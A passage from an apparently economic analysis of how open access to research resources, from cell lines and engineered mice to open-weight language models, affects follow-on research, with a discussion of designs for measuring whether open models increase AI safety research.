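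People can also get round a ban. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it, including China and Russia, than elsewhere. Bonabi and colleagues checked for disguised connections and for switching to other models, and concluded that neither had materially affected their results. Italy's ban lasted four weeks, which may have been too short for most people there to bother with workarounds. Where workarounds are common, though, a study of lost access will underestimate what the model contributes.

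None of this applies directly to LLaMA. The Italian developers lost a finished chatbot that helped them write code, while LLaMA's users gained a model they could take apart and retrain. It is also hard to cut off access to open weights in the same way, because people who have downloaded a model keep their copies when its developer withdraws it.

### Who uses open-weight models in science

More is known about who uses open-weight models than about the models' effects. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles and identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model as a research tool or studied one. The count excludes papers that only disclosed using a model for help with writing or similar tasks. Dunivin separated papers that used one model family, whose authors had to choose which to use, from papers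 that used several, often to compare them.

| Model family, January–June 2026 | Share of papers using one family | Share of papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, proprietary) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Chinese, mostly open-weight) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta, open-weight) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek (Chinese, open-weight) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

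GPT's share of the single-family papers was 80.9 percent in 2023. In 2026, Chinese models made up about 60 percent of the open-weight choices, and Llama's share had fallen from 12.0 percent in 2025.

These shares are descriptive, but Dunivin also ran regressions that adjust for publication date and field. In those regressions, papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, compared with papers that had no visible link to China. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this would raise a 25 percent chance to about 43 percent.

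The difference comes entirely from Chinese models. In 2026 the adjusted chance of choosing a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1 percent for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2 percent for papers with no link to China. For other open-weight models, the chances were 15.0 and 18.5 percent respectively. Dunivin concludes that scientists are not choosing models simply because they are open. The regressions show only associations, and Dunivin can't separate the influence of price, performance, language and institutional support. The affiliation data are also incomplete, covering 82 percent of papers that used proprietary models but only 66 percent of those that used open-weight ones.

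Open-weight models look much more dominant in a broader count. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that 78 percent of the foundation models that scientists had adopted since 2019 were open-weight. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks. Most of those in use were for analysing images. When scientists adopted an open model, they customised it 40 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for closed models. Open weights make customising easier, but the gap is partly a selection effect, because people who plan to customise a model will also look for an open one.

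*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked 104,226 papers to their funding. Among papers that used or extended a model, the open-weight share fell from 95.8 percent in 2018–2022 to 91.8 percent in 2023–2025. This is compatible with the rise that Dunivin found. Nearly all the older image and language models were open, so the open-weight share could only fall once scientists took up GPT. Dunivin's data start in 2023, when GPT already dominated.

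Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers whose authors acknowledged cloud or API credits from companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve an open-weight model. They present this as an association. Among papers with complete country data, the difference shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. A laboratory that wants to use GPT has good reason to apply for OpenAI's credits, so the choice of model may explain the funding. Their measure of openness also covers papers that only mention a model, which make up 64 percent of the sample.

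The decline in Llama's share shows why user counts can't replace an estimate like Habibi's. If Meta had never released its later models, many of their users would probably have chosen Qwen or another open-weight family. There were fewer good substitutes in February 2023, so the first LLaMA may have added more than a typical release does. Habibi's other results also suggest this, because developers tend to keep back the models that would add most to what researchers already have. When a new model leads the best existing open model by 10 points on a 100-point benchmark, its developer is 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it.

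## Why the estimates differ and what they leave out

The estimates for these resources range from no important effect to a threefold increase. The table lists the main estimates, each with the assumption that seems most likely to fail.

| Resource | What changed | Unit | Comparison group | Outcome | Estimate | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines | Three collections moved to a public repository | Paper | Similar papers from the same journal and year | Citations | +58 to +125% | Citations to both groups would have faded at the same rate |
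| Celera's genes | Restrictive terms ended when the public project sequenced each gene | Gene | Other genes, and Celera genes freed a year apart | Papers, gene–trait links, diagnostic tests | 20 to 30% less under Celera's terms | Earlier papers capture how promising a gene was |
| Patented genes | The patent office granted an application instead of refusing it | Gene | Genes in refused applications | Papers and commercial investment | No important effect | An examiner's leniency matters only through the grant |
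| Engineered mice | A simple licence replaced DuPont's terms | Paper | Mice made by other methods | Citations | +27% (OncoMouse), +47% (Cre-lox) | Neither method became more popular for other reasons |
| Landsat images | Lower price and free sharing | Block of land | Blocks with few images | Papers | Three times as many | Better sensors and cheaper computers did not favour well-covered blocks |
| Kinect | A $150 sensor did the work of costly cameras | Researcher | Engineers with similar records | Papers | +9% for people already in the field | Computer vision would not have outgrown other engineering anyway |
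| AlphaFold | Free predicted structures | Protein | Proteins already solved by experiment | Papers | +16 to +25% | Interest would not have moved to unsolved proteins anyway |
| AlphaFold | Free predicted structures | Protein | Proteins with poorer predictions | Deposited structures | +14%, top quarter against bottom quarter | The adjustments capture the spread of cryo-EM |
| LLaMA | Meta released the weights, which then leaked | Researcher | Other AI researchers | GitHub activity | An increase | Interest in language models was not already growing faster |

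### Different treatments and different outcomes

The access shocks were different treatments, so there is no reason to expect their effects to be the same size. The cell lines got better custody, the OncoMouse agreement removed a legal threat, Landsat's images became cheaper, and AlphaFold gave biologists predictions that they could not have obtained before. The cases are too few and too different to rank the treatments.

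Some of the spread arises because the Celera estimate is a loss from restriction, while most of the others are gains from access. If a gene under Celera's terms has 20 to 30 percent less research than it would otherwise have had, lifting the terms raises research by 25 to 43 percent (1/0.8 and 1/0.7). The 30 percent estimate for both types of mice together falls within that range. Williams noted the similarity, citing 20 to 40 percent from an early draft of the mouse study. But the match may be a coincidence, because the Celera study counted papers about a gene and the mouse study counted citations to a paper.

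Ratios also look large when the starting number is small. The average Landsat block had 0.15 papers a year, so a threefold increase adds less than half a paper a year.

Estimates can depend as much on the outcome measured as on the resource studied. Counting only single-subject papers citing the cell lines would have shown a decline, and counting only applied journals citing the Cre-lox mice would have shown hardly any change.

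Counts of papers also miss unpublished research. Williams points out that if a licence shifts work from universities to companies, which have less reason to publish, the number of papers can fall while the amount of research stays the same. Counting diagnostic tests avoids this problem, because a test on the market is visible whether or not its developer publishes. In the mouse study, 97.5 percent of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution, so the citation counts include little company research.

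Research and products are correlated across genes. About 70 percent of the genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 had more than ten papers from 1970 to 2000, and almost none of the other genes did. This correlation does not mean that ten extra papers would produce a test.

The estimates also depend on the statistical model and the length of follow-up. Furman and Stern first estimated the effect of deposit at just over 50 percent, using an ordinary regression on the logarithm of citations, and then at 71 percent, using a count model with the same baselines. Furman and Stern followed most of the cell lines for about 18 years after the transfer, while Murray and colleagues followed the mice for about six. Both effects grew with time, so the two averages would differ even if the effects had grown identically.

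### Displacement

As in the AlphaFold case, a shift of a tenth of the papers between two equally large topics raises the ratio between them by 22 percent without adding any research. The same ratio can also come with real growth. In this example, two topics have 100 papers a year each, and one of them gets a free dataset:

| | Topic with the dataset | Other topic | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
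| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Ten papers move | 110 | 90 | 1.22 | 200 |
| Five move and 11 are new | 116 | 95 | 1.22 | 211 |
| None move and 22 are new | 122 | 100 | 1.22 | 222 |

A moved paper affects the ratio twice, as a gain for the topic and a loss for the comparison group. If the comparison group is large, the loss barely changes the ratio. For example, if the ten papers come from a group of 10,000, the ratio is 1.10/0.999, or about 1.10, which correctly measures the ten papers that the topic gained. But none of them adds to the total number of papers. The Celera and mouse studies have very large comparison groups, so their estimates avoid the double counting but may still include moved papers.

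As Williams notes, displacement depends partly on whether the supply of scientists, money and equipment can grow. If it is fixed, more work on one topic means less on others, unless the resource also saves time. AlphaFold's templates and Kinect's tracking software did save time, so they could have raised total output with the same staff. The change in DuPont's terms probably saved less, mainly the time spent on paperwork and on making mice that already existed elsewhere.

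Tests for displacement, such as the related-articles test in the cell-line study, work best when the losses fall on a few identifiable topics, because the losses must be large relative to chance variation to be detected. A topic that averages 100 papers a year will typically vary by about ten, so a loss of ten papers from one topic is hard to detect. With 25 such cases, the combined loss would be 250 papers out of 2,500, five times the typical chance variation of 50. But if the papers in each case came from 50 neighbouring topics instead of one, the loss would be 250 out of 125,000, which is less than the chance variation of about 350, so no test on those neighbours would reliably find it.

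Another approach is to follow people instead of topics. The Kinect study counted papers on any subject, so an engineer who wrote a paper on motion sensing instead of sound waves had the same total. This accounts for shifts within one person's work, but not for competition between people for grants, students and journal space. Counting the output of whole fields or countries would include more of that competition but leave very few units to compare.

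Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, measured topics and total output separately, but studied a change in political pressure rather than access. In early 2025 the US government began to screen research grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis", and the press published lists of them. Rohner and colleagues compared economists' working papers from universities that rely heavily on federal money with those from universities that rely on it less. The chance that a paper used a listed word in discussing gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the heavily reliant universities.

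They found no fall in the number of papers specific to those universities, so the economists seem to have changed their topics without writing fewer papers. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of the three subjects. The rest came from papers that only touched on them, where authors may have changed little more than the wording. A study of a shared resource could likewise check whether people changed their research questions or only started to mention the resource.

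### Many papers but few events

A study can have thousands of observations and still depend on two or three events. The standard errors in the Celera study, like those in the cell line and mouse studies, do not account for factors that affect many units at once.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the unexplained changes in citations to n papers all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the papers contain as much information about their average as this number of independent papers:

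n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The largest of the three cell-line collections supplied 72 linked papers. If the correlation among them were only 0.1, they would count as about nine independent papers (72/8.1), and a standard error that ignored the correlation would be nearly three times too small. Adding papers from the same collection would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would count as only ten.

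A permutation test deals with this by measuring how unusual the estimate would be if the event had made no difference. The analyst takes a set of comparable groups, pretends that the event happened to a different one, and estimates the "effect" again. She repeats this for every possible choice and counts how many of the estimates are at least as large as the real one, including the real one. The p-value is that count divided by the number of choices.

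The researcher has to reassign the event at the level where it happened. If whole collections moved, she must shuffle collections, because shuffling individual papers would again treat the papers as independent. The test also assumes that the event was equally likely to happen to any group, so it isn't convincing if, for example, only collections in a fast-growing field were likely to move.

The mouse study shows how little evidence a few groups can provide. The agreements opened access to two of the four types of mouse it covers. There are six ways to choose two types out of four, so even if the actual pair gave the largest estimate of the six, the p-value would be 1/6, or 0.17. If the analyst also varies which of the two agreements came first, there are 12 possibilities, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.08.

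For the cell lines, an analyst would need other specialist collections that stayed where they were. Adding 17 of them to the three that moved would give 1,140 ways to choose three collections from 20, enough to allow a very small p-value. Finding those collections and their linked papers would improve the study more than adding papers from the same three.

When one event affects everyone, as AlphaFold did, analysts have to compare groups that were more and less exposed to it. They can shuffle exposure between proteins or families of related proteins, but a second event with the same pattern of exposure would still bias the result. Rohner and colleagues have this problem because universities that rely on federal money also had other troubles in 2025. Their estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for signs of financial distress, one of the most likely alternative explanations.

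The analyst can also pretend that the event happened earlier. One of the AlphaFold studies did this once, using 2016 as a false release date. With eight earlier years to choose from, the lowest possible p-value is 1/9, so the test works better as a warning sign than as proof of an effect.

### When resources open at different dates

If access changes at several dates, economists have more events to study, but the usual regression can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, every paper would get 10 citations per period without access, and access adds 2 citations in the first period and 6 in the second.

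| Citations per paper | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, opens in period 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late group, opens in period 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Access raises citations for both groups in every period after they open, by 2, 6 and 2, an average of 3.3. But if the groups are the same size, a regression with fixed effects for groups and periods estimates an effect of exactly zero.

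The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed why this happens. The regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the possible two-group comparisons, some of which use units that already have access as the comparison group. This example has two comparisons, weighted equally. From period 1 to period 2, the early group gains 2 citations and the late group gains none, which correctly gives 2. From period 2 to period 3, the late group gains 2 and the early group gains 4, which gives −2. The early group gained 4 only because its own effect was still growing.

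His method lists these comparisons and their weights, so readers can see how much of an estimate depends on the misleading ones. If the effect appeared immediately and stayed constant, the early group would be a valid comparison.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed an estimator that avoids these comparisons. It estimates a separate effect for each group in each period, comparing the group only with units that have not yet gained access or never do, and then averages the results with weights the analyst chooses. In the example, it can estimate only the early group's effect in period 2, because everyone has access by period 3. Adding a third group that never gains access and stays at 10 citations makes all three effects measurable, and their average is 3.3. With three groups of equal size, the ordinary regression would give 2.

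The newer estimators still rely on parallel trends, and they are often less precise because they discard some comparisons. They also don't increase the number of events, which is still two in a study of 500 papers with two opening dates.

This problem is probably small for the mice and Celera's genes, because in both cases the dates are a year apart and most of the comparison units never had their terms changed. The two cell-line models without comparison papers are more exposed to it. They compare papers whose materials were deposited at different ages, and the effect of deposit seems to have grown for a decade, so their estimates of 58 and 63 percent could be too low.

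### Which resources get studied

The events that economists study tend to involve resources that mattered, because a collection that nobody uses attracts no interest when it changes hands. Economists also need records that link the resource to later work, such as the paper that ATCC lists for each cell line or the template that a crystallographer names. Software that people use without citing it leaves far fewer such records.

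Furman and Stern report that the World Federation for Culture Collections listed more than 550 collections of living material in 2009. Their estimate comes from three transfers into ATCC, the largest of these collections. A small national collection may have fewer users and less equipment for testing cells, so a deposit there could have a much smaller effect.

Suppose 20 of 100 resources each raise follow-on research by 50 percent and the other 80 have no effect. The average effect is 10 percent. If economists study only the resources with many users and good records, and those are the same 20 that worked, the published average will be 50 percent even if every study is correct.

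Publication can add to the bias. Rohner and colleagues cite evidence that statistically significant results are more likely to be published. If the true effect is 10 percent and a study's standard error is 15 percentage points, only estimates above about 29 percent will be significantly positive. About one study in ten would produce such an estimate by chance, and these estimates would average about 36 percent.

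Sampat and Williams's work on gene patents shows that journals do publish null results on prominent questions. Still, a funder should not use the middle of the published estimates to forecast the effect of the next resource. The table's figures are better evidence that access can have a large effect than of how large the effect usually is.

### From an effect to a value

A resource can have a positive effect on research and still not be worth its cost. Furman and Stern had no direct measure of how deposits affected research productivity, so they compared costs per citation instead of attempting a full cost–benefit analysis.

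The information these estimates leave out can change whether a resource is worth its cost. In a hypothetical example, a resource costs $2 million, and 100 more papers appear on its topic. Each paper is worth $200,000 to society and costs $150,000 in salaries and supplies. If all 100 papers are additional, they bring a net benefit of $5 million, or $3 million after paying for the resource. If 70 of them replace equally valuable papers on other topics, the other 30 bring $1.5 million, which leaves a net loss of $500,000. If each of the 70 is instead worth $20,000 more than the paper it replaced, that adds $1.4 million, for a net gain of $900,000. With a large comparison group, the difference-in-differences estimate would be almost the same in all three cases.

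The quality of the added work is therefore important, but there is little evidence on it. After the cell lines moved, citations from top journals rose by 110 percent and those from other journals by 72 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Citations from authors at the top 50 American universities rose by 98 percent and those from other authors by 81 percent. The added research seems to have been at least as prominent as the rest, though prominence is only a rough guide to value.

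None of these studies measured what the researchers would have done otherwise. Williams notes that distorting their choices could do substantial harm if owners tend to restrict the most valuable technologies. Scientists who avoid those technologies would then give up better projects than a comparison of average topics would suggest.

The calculation must also include the incentive to build the resource at all. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, names three things economists need to know to judge how patents affect research investment: what effect requiring inventors to disclose their inventions has, how stronger patents affect investment in new technologies, and how patents on existing technologies affect follow-on innovation. Most of the evidence on genes and mice concerns only the third. Celera's entry into the genome race and the count of new mice provide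 some evidence about investment, but it is much weaker.

If a policy of opening every resource raises the use of each one by 30 percent, it still reduces total use when the number of new resources falls by more than 23 percent (1 − 1/1.30), assuming the lost resources would have been as useful as the others. Murray and colleagues set aside the question of who should pay for the original mice, though they mention public funding of the research and public purchase of private patents as possible answers. Incentives to create resources hardly matter for an existing collection whose keeper is retiring, but they could matter more than the gain in use for a rule that covers every future resource.

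## Which designs could show whether open models cause more safety research

Nobody seems to have estimated how much safety research an open-weight model causes. Habibi found that language-model researchers became more active on GitHub after LLaMA's release, but the measure covers all their public code, not just safety work. Economists could adapt several designs from the earlier cases, but all of them need a count of safety papers and face problems that did not arise with mice or genes.

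### Why models are harder to study than mice

An open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day, so it leaves no unaffected group like the knock-out mice in the DuPont study.

Good substitutes for an open model also arrive quickly, whereas a new line of mice took at least 18 months to make. After Meta released Llama, Mistral in France and then Alibaba and DeepSeek in China released their own open models, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a leading company opened its best model, researchers would therefore get an open model of that quality only about four months sooner than if they waited for a rival to release one.

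Suppose having an open model of a given ability increases safety research by 30 percent, and a rival would have opened a similar model four months later. The first release then adds 30 percent for four months, which averages 10 percent over a year and about 3 percent over three years. A government deciding whether to restrict open weights in general needs the 30 percent figure. A study of a single release can't easily provide it, because without that release researchers would usually have had another open model to use.

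Releases also coincide with surges of interest and money. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, reports an especially big jump in safety research in 2023. Meta released LLaMA that year, but it was also ChatGPT's first full year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a forum post, tracked papers at three large machine-learning conferences and found that the share about safety grew from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers it could check for 2026 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. That count misses some links, but dedicated safety money probably doesn't directly explain most of the growth, while a general rise of interest in language models could.

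AI companies never publish much of their safety work, and their researchers can examine their own models regardless of what outsiders can access. If open weights let someone do at a university what used to require a job at an AI company, published safety papers will increase partly because the work has moved to where people publish. Conference counts also leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers publish a lot. The forum post found only five conference papers on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. Open weights should be especially useful for such work.

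### Counting safety papers

Safety papers carry no standard label, so an economist has to choose a definition and apply it to tens of thousands of papers. The forum post used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from their titles and abstracts, and put 2,328 of them under safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) took a similar approach to 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory started with papers its staff had labelled by hand, then used keyword rules and similar clues to build a model that predicts the labels staff would give, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*.

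Definitions of safety research differ a good deal. Silva and the forum post keep research on fairness separate from safety, whereas *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) includes it, along with work on law and policy. If a release led many people to study bias in open models, only the count that uses the broader definition would rise.

Even with an agreed definition, a classifier makes mistakes. In an invented example, 400 of 10,000 papers are about safety. The classifier finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so it counts 360 + 96 = 456. Suppose a release raises the number of safety papers by 30 percent, to 520, while other papers stay at 9,600. The classifier then counts 468 + 96 = 564, an increase of only 24 percent. The increase looks smaller because the same 96 wrongly flagged papers are in both counts. The missed papers don't affect the percentage,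 because the classifier misses the same share before and after.

Mistakes do more harm if their rate changes after the release. Suppose the number of safety papers stays at 400, but authors start to use words like "alignment" for ordinary work on making models follow instructions. If the classifier now wrongly flags 2 percent of other papers as safety research, its count rises 21 percent to 552.

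An analyst can correct for this by checking a random sample by hand. With s for the share of safety papers that the classifier finds and f for the share of other papers that it wrongly flags:

true safety papers = (flagged papers − f × all papers) / (s − f)

This gives (456 − 100) / 0.89 = 400 in the first case and (552 − 200) / 0.88 = 400 in the last. The analyst has to estimate s and f separately for each period and each group, because using a single average would not remove the false increase.

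The definitions can cause a subtler mistake. Silva counts work on interpreting "highly capable systems" as safety, but puts explanations of narrow models under reliability. If a researcher who has been studying how a small model stores facts asks the same question about LLaMA, her paper could count as safety for the first time. The release would then appear to have created safety research when it had only changed the model she used. One remedy is to hide the names and sizes of models before classifying the abstracts. Dunivin masked model names in a similar way when training software to tell whether a paper had used a model or merely mentioned it. That software agreed with its training labels 89 percent of the time, so it could also link safety papers to the models they used.

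### AI-assisted writing

Researchers have been publishing more since late 2022 partly because AI helps them write. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, followed social scientists whose titles and abstracts began to use words typical of ChatGPT. They published 19 percent more than matched authors in 2023, 42 percent more in 2024 and 72 percent more in 2025. The figures may be too high for the same reason as those for the later Kinect entrants, because the telltale words are easier to spot in people who publish a lot.

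Year fixed effects would not fully remove this growth because it varies across researchers and fields. Filimonovic and colleagues found larger gains among early-career researchers and authors from countries whose languages are distant from English, and by 2025 somewhat larger gains in fields that involve a lot of coding. If writing with AI raises a researcher's output by 42 percent, and half the researchers on one topic and 30 percent on another write with it, output rises by 21 percent on the first topic and 13 percent on the second. The ratio of the first topic's output to the second's then rises by 7 percent with no change in anyone's access to weights.

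The timing varies too. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compares mathematics preprints with a weighted mix of other fields that had followed the same path until the end of 2025. From January to August 2026, mathematics output was 11.9 percent above the mix. Nee and colleagues think AI is a likely reason, though their comparison can't prove it. If they are right, AI affected mathematics output more than three years after ChatGPT came out, and a single adjustment for late 2022 would miss it.

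A more reliable outcome measure is the share of each researcher's papers that concern safety. If AI speeds up all of a researcher's papers equally, this share stays the same. It can still change if AI helps more with one kind of work, such as running experiments on an open model.

### Five designs compared

The table ranks the designs by how likely they are to produce a believable answer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.

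| Rank | Design | Treated units | Comparison group | Data | Likeliest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut-off or lenient reviewer | Applicants just above the line for a computing grant | Applicants just below it | The funder's scores and every applicant's later papers | Rejected applicants find computers elsewhere |
| 2 | Exposure | Safety topics that need a model's internals | Safety topics that need only its text output | Classified papers before and after a release | Better chatbots helped the comparison topics at the same time |
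| 3 | Withdrawal | Groups that fine-tuned a closed model | Groups that fine-tuned open ones | Full texts that show which models each group used | The two kinds of group differ in skills and resources |
| 4 | Chance timing | Models that opened late | Similar models that stayed closed | Safety papers that used each model | Papers move from one model to another |
| 5 | Licence change | Models whose terms became looser | Models whose terms stayed the same | Safety papers that used each model | Developers loosen terms when interest is already changing |

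### Applicants near a cut-off

Suppose a funder scores proposals for computing time and accepts those with at least 70 points out of 100. Applicants with 69 and 71 points are probably much alike, so a difference in their later output is mostly an effect of the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It is relevant to open models because, although the weights are free, many academics need a grant to pay for the machines that run a large model.

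Some programmes also have reviewers who mark more generously than others. If the programme assigns reviewers to proposals at random, an analyst can use a reviewer's generosity in the same way as a patent examiner's leniency.

The main difficulty is getting enough applicants. Suppose 100 people on each side of the line write an average of two safety papers in the next two years, with a standard deviation of three. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is then about 0.8 papers, so the study could detect only an effect of about 40 percent or more. Pooling several rounds of grants would reduce the margin of error. Winners might also describe their existing work as safety research to please the funder, as some economists seem to have changed their wording under political pressure. That would push the estimate up, while rejected applicants who found computing time elsewhere would pull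 it down.

Companies have run programmes of this kind, but the known ones make poor experiments. Meta's approvals for LLaMA stopped mattering after about a week, when the model leaked. OpenAI's 2026 restriction on fine-tuning had a cut-off that organisations could easily meet. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, from 2 July an organisation could start new fine-tuning jobs only if it had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI told customers about the change on 7 May, four days after the 60 days began, so anyone who wanted to stay eligible had eight weeks to send a single request. The organisations that lost access were therefore mostly those that did not care about it.

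The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff. It would show what they do when given the means to use an open model, which a funder could act on, but not how much safety research would disappear if nobody had open models.

### Topics that need a model's internals

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, so they need to see the numbers inside it. Red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, often requires only a chatbot's replies. An open-weight release should therefore help interpretability more than red-teaming, much as AlphaFold's predictions added most for proteins whose structures nobody had solved.

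Of the five designs, only this one lets researchers study a major open release with public data. At the three conferences in the forum post, interpretability is the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, and red-teaming has 286. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, in 2023. At least part of this shift probably began before Meta released LLaMA, because two of the three conferences had already closed their 2023 submissions by then.

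The ChatGPT API and GPT-4 both came out within three weeks of LLaMA and gave red-teamers much more to test. This added papers on the comparison topics, which makes the estimated effect of open models too low. In an invented example, papers on internals triple after the release and papers on outputs double, a ratio of 1.5. If the better chatbots increased papers on outputs by a quarter, those papers would have grown only 1.6 times without them, and the true ratio is 3/1.6, or about 1.9. Open models also help researchers who need only text, because they can run a model thousands of times without paying its developer, and this lowers the estimate further.

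Other errors push the estimate up. Interpretability may have become more popular for reasons unrelated to open models, and the change in labels when researchers move to a more capable model would also add papers to this topic. Image models offer a partial check, since researchers already had the weights of many of them before 2023. Suppose that papers on the internals of image models grew by a factor of 1.5 and papers on their outputs by a factor of 1.2, a ratio of 1.25. Dividing the language-model ratio of 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2. This corrects for a general rise in interest in model internals, but not for a rise specific to language models.

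Conference papers alone are too few to measure the effect reliably. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 101 in 2023. If papers on internals went from 20 to 60 and papers on outputs from 25 to 50, the ratio of their growth would again be 1.5, but the 95 percent interval would run from 0.75 to 3 even if it accounted only for chance variation in the counts. The study would also need to include preprints and compare many narrow topics instead of two broad ones.

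Following people would also be better than following topics. An analyst could score researchers by how often their papers up to 2022 used a model's internals, then compare how much safety work the high and low scorers did afterwards, whether or not they ever downloaded LLaMA. Fixing the scores in advance avoids the selection that spoiled the estimate for later Kinect users. But this design leaves out students who entered the field because of open models, and they may account for much of the effect.

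### When a company withdraws a model

Nobody can withdraw open weights after their release, so this design applies only to models that people use through a company's servers. Two withdrawals that seem promising at first are not much use.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would close Codex, its code-writing model, three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer-science preprints from after August 2021 that named Codex in their abstracts. OpenAI then relented, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes a promise on Twitter to "continue to support it for researchers". Researchers had to apply, and OpenAI chose whom to admit. OpenAI's records later list the main Codex model among those due to shut down on 4 January 2024, more than nine months after the planned closure.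 Customers of Microsoft's cloud service who had already set up the model could use it until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

The researchers with the most reason to keep Codex could therefore probably do so. The sample is also small, at 96 papers in about 19 months, or about 30 every six months. A count of 30 typically varies by five or six by chance, so a study could detect a complete halt but not a drop of a fifth. Perhaps only a few of these papers were about safety.

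Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June and restored it only 19 days later, on 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough and shut everyone out. If Americans had kept access, they could have been the comparison group in an excellent natural experiment.

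Researchers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's earlier models remained available. Even if every safety project had stopped for the 19 days, a year's output would have fallen by about 5 percent, and some of the lost work would have appeared later. If one project in ten had stopped, a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year would have lost about five, while chance alone typically changes a count of that size by about 30. Daily coding activity might show a dip, but users of rival models would be a doubtful comparison group because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports.

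The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service is a better candidate. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Safety researchers use fine-tuning, for example, to build a flaw into a model and test whether others can find it. Suppose groups that relied on OpenAI switch to open weights, and their output of safety research holds steady relative to that of groups that always used open weights. This would suggest that open models had prevented a loss. The two kinds of group probably differ, since a laboratory that pays OpenAI to do the training may have fewer engineers. Some groups will also switch early because OpenAI gave eight months' notice, so the study should date the treatment from the notice in May 2026. An analyst can still choose the groups and record their output before the closure.

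### Models opened at different dates

To adapt the comparison of Celera genes freed a year apart to AI, researchers would need models of similar ability that became open at different times for reasons unrelated to research.

Developers rarely choose dates that way. Habibi found that they tend to hold back models that are well ahead of the open competition. A model that opens late has therefore often lost its lead. Grok-1 is one of the better cases. Elon Musk's company xAI first offered it as a chatbot, then opened it in March 2024, shortly after Musk sued OpenAI over its retreat from openness. Demand from researchers doesn't seem to have driven that date. But Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, too many for most university laboratories to run, and they already had smaller open models that suited them better.

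GPT-2 is another case, and it avoids the effects of both ChatGPT and AI-assisted writing. OpenAI released the model's four sizes in stages between February and November 2019 because it was worried about misuse. But there was hardly any safety research to count, as the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers that year.

A deeper problem is that the number of papers using a model will nearly always rise once people can download it, even though some of the researchers would otherwise have done the same study on another model. This displacement matters less with genes, since knowledge about one gene doesn't replace knowledge about another. But for many safety questions, one language model works about as well as another.

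### Looser licences

Microsoft released the weights of Phi-2, a small language model, for research use only in December 2023. In January 2024, it switched to a licence that allows almost any use, without changing the model.

A month is too short to measure how much research the first licence allowed. Academics could already do safety research under it, so the change benefited companies, whose safety work often stays private. Universities, by contrast, refused to sign DuPont's terms. A good AI case would need a licence that kept researchers out for a year or more while the model remained worth studying. Few models remain worth studying that long, because open rivals soon catch up.

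### Why more safety papers need not mean less risk

Open weights help everyone who works on AI. If a release raised all machine-learning research by the same percentage, it would add about 11 other papers for every safety paper, given safety's 2026 share of 8.3 percent. Many of those other papers would be harmless or useful, but some would make AI systems more capable without making them safer. A study should therefore use the same design to count capabilities research, and report both effects.

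Paper counts also don't measure misuse. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports critics' warnings that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that its developer can't fix flaws in copies already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that technical ways to reduce these risks are still emerging and often sacrifice some benefits of openness.

Some safety research exists only because open models create risks. If a company opens a powerful model and 50 groups each publish a paper on how to stop people from removing its safeguards, the release has caused 50 safety papers, but many of them address a danger that the release created.

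## How a study of an alignment testbed could be built

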